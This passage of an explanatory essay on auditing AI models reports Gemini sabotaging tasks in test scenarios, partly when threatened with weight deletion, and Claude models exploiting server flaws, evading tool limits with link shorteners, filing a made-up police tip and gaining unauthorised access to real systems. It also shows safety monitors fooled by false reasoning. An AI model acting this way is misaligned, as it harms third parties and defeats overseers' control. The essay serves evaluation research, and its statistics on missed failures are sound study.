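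Nobody had planted these behaviours, so they are natural failures of models that people use. The 2% to 3% average does not show how often Gemini sabotages real work, because the researchers designed the scenarios to elicit sabotage. It also does not show whether the failures were concentrated in a few scenarios. Misbehaviour in 40% of runs in one scenario and none in the other 16 would give an average of 2.4%.

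Lindner and colleagues trace many of the cases to overeagerness. Gemini sometimes played along too readily with the role a scenario suggested, and sometimes pursued its assigned goal too far. To find what triggered the misbehaviour, they had an investigator agent change parts of a scenario and rerun it. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) lowered the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. Removing phrases that described Gemini as a powerful AI in a sandboxed environment (one cut off from other systems) lowered the rate further.

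The first change could mean that the threat had prompted Gemini to act like a rebellious AI in a story, or that Gemini wanted to preserve itself and had less reason for sabotage once the threat was gone. The second change is better evidence of role-playing, because calling a model powerful does not affect what it would gain from sabotage.

Across the scenarios, sabotage tended to fall close to zero when the researchers made the setting more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. Gemini usually behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested, so one might expect realism alone to raise the rate. That it fell instead supports the researchers' view that the scenarios caused much of the misbehaviour. The rate in real use may still be above zero. Even if a scenario produced no sabotage in 300 runs, the true rate could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, which would matter for a model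 that performs millions of tasks.

### Failures that Anthropic recognised afterwards

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes behaviours that the company observed in its own tests and daily use of Claude. The October review sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
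- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and used the police tip form to report a sighting it had made up. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions forbade logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The instructions covered the harmful actions the researchers had expected, which did not include making a false statement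 to the police.

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The police system had marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, and reached lower-risk tests such as this one last. That order is sensible, but it leaves failures in apparently safe tests unnoticed for longer.

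Researchers can measure how long a failure took to detect even when they don't know how many failures exist. For example, Anthropic discovered in August that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to real systems in January. But an average of such delays would be too short, because it would leave out failures that nobody has found yet.

Anthropic attributes the false tip to Claude's persistence in trying to finish its task. Persistence could also explain the three categories in which Claude exploited a flaw or got around a limit, but it fits some of the other form submissions less well. Novaknown reports that in a related test, Claude had instructions to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. Cases in the same category can therefore have different causes and need different fixes. These cases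 do not show how often Claude submits forms it should not submit. To measure that, researchers would also need to count the runs in which Claude reached such a form and did not submit it.

#### Why earlier audits missed a severe failure

The January case was one of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

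After the incidents, Anthropic built such an exercise as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that concerned Anthropic most, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%. The earlier audits had missed this behaviour because nobody had tested this situation, and running more conversations on the existing scenarios might not have found it.

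Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed, as their written reasoning stated, that these were part of the simulation. It then restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. As with Gram's edited scenarios, Anthropic changed the evidence to test an explanation that it could not settle by reading the transcripts alone.

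### Estimating what two searches missed

Two independent searches of the same system can give an estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 failures, another finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the failures, its 10 findings imply a total of 30:

estimated total = first team's findings × second team's findings ÷ shared findings = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

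Together, the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different failures, so about 12 remain unfound. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many of the next catch have marks. Software engineers have applied the calculation to faults that separate inspectors found in the same document or code.

With so few findings, the estimate is very rough. If there really are 30 failures, and one team finds 12 of them while the other independently finds 10, the overlap will be between 2 and 6 about 95% of the time. An overlap of 2 gives an estimate of 60 failures, and an overlap of 6 gives 20.

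False findings also distort the estimate. If 3 of the first team's findings and 2 of the second's are false, and none of these are shared, the estimate should be 9 × 8 ÷ 4 = 18 instead of 30. The estimate also depends on which findings the teams count as the same. People often describe the same group of photographs differently, and if strict matching reduces the overlap from 4 to 2, the estimate doubles.

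#### Shared blind spots

The calculation assumes that finding a failure does not make the other team more likely to find it. In practice, both teams will probably find the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones. Suppose a model has 20 easy failures and 80 hard ones, and each team independently has a 50% chance of finding each easy failure and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. On average:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
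|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Found by each team | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Found by both teams | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

The estimated total is 14 × 14 ÷ 5.2, or about 38. Together, the teams have found about 23 failures, so they would think they had missed 15, when they had actually missed 77. The overlap is large mostly because some failures are easy to find.

Failures that neither team could find do not affect the estimate. If both teams test only short conversations, the estimate will be the same however many failures appear only in long ones.

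The estimate can also be too high. If two teams divide the work, their findings will overlap little even if they find almost everything. For example, the low overlap between topics in the AdaTest++ study does not show that testers missed a huge number of failures, because they worked on two different models and tasks.

When many people search, a formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of findings they all missed. It squares the number of findings that only one person named and divides by twice the number that exactly two people named. In the Deblinder study, three hypotheses were named once and two were named twice, which gives 3² ÷ (2 × 2), or about two more hypotheses. This estimates how many more hypotheses similar practitioners might suggest after reading the same reports, not how many weaknesses the detector has. It is probably too low even for that, because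 each practitioner was told to form only two or three hypotheses.

#### Anthropic's repeated search

Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents shows why a large overlap between searches can be misleading. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access that contained a fourth, the January incident. Anthropic noticed the gap only while preparing material for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Comparing the two scans gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents, which would imply that none remained to be found.

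But the scans were not independent. Both relied on AI to review transcripts, and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the second. In the second scan, Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that passed an initial filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would not have read any incident without those signs.

AI reviewers may also share a weakness. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's false reasoning that the environment was simulated. The wider scan did find that incident, but two reviewers that accept the same false reasoning could both miss other incidents. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate, with access to Anthropic employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If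 METR searches those transcripts with different methods, its findings will be a better comparison than another scan by Claude.
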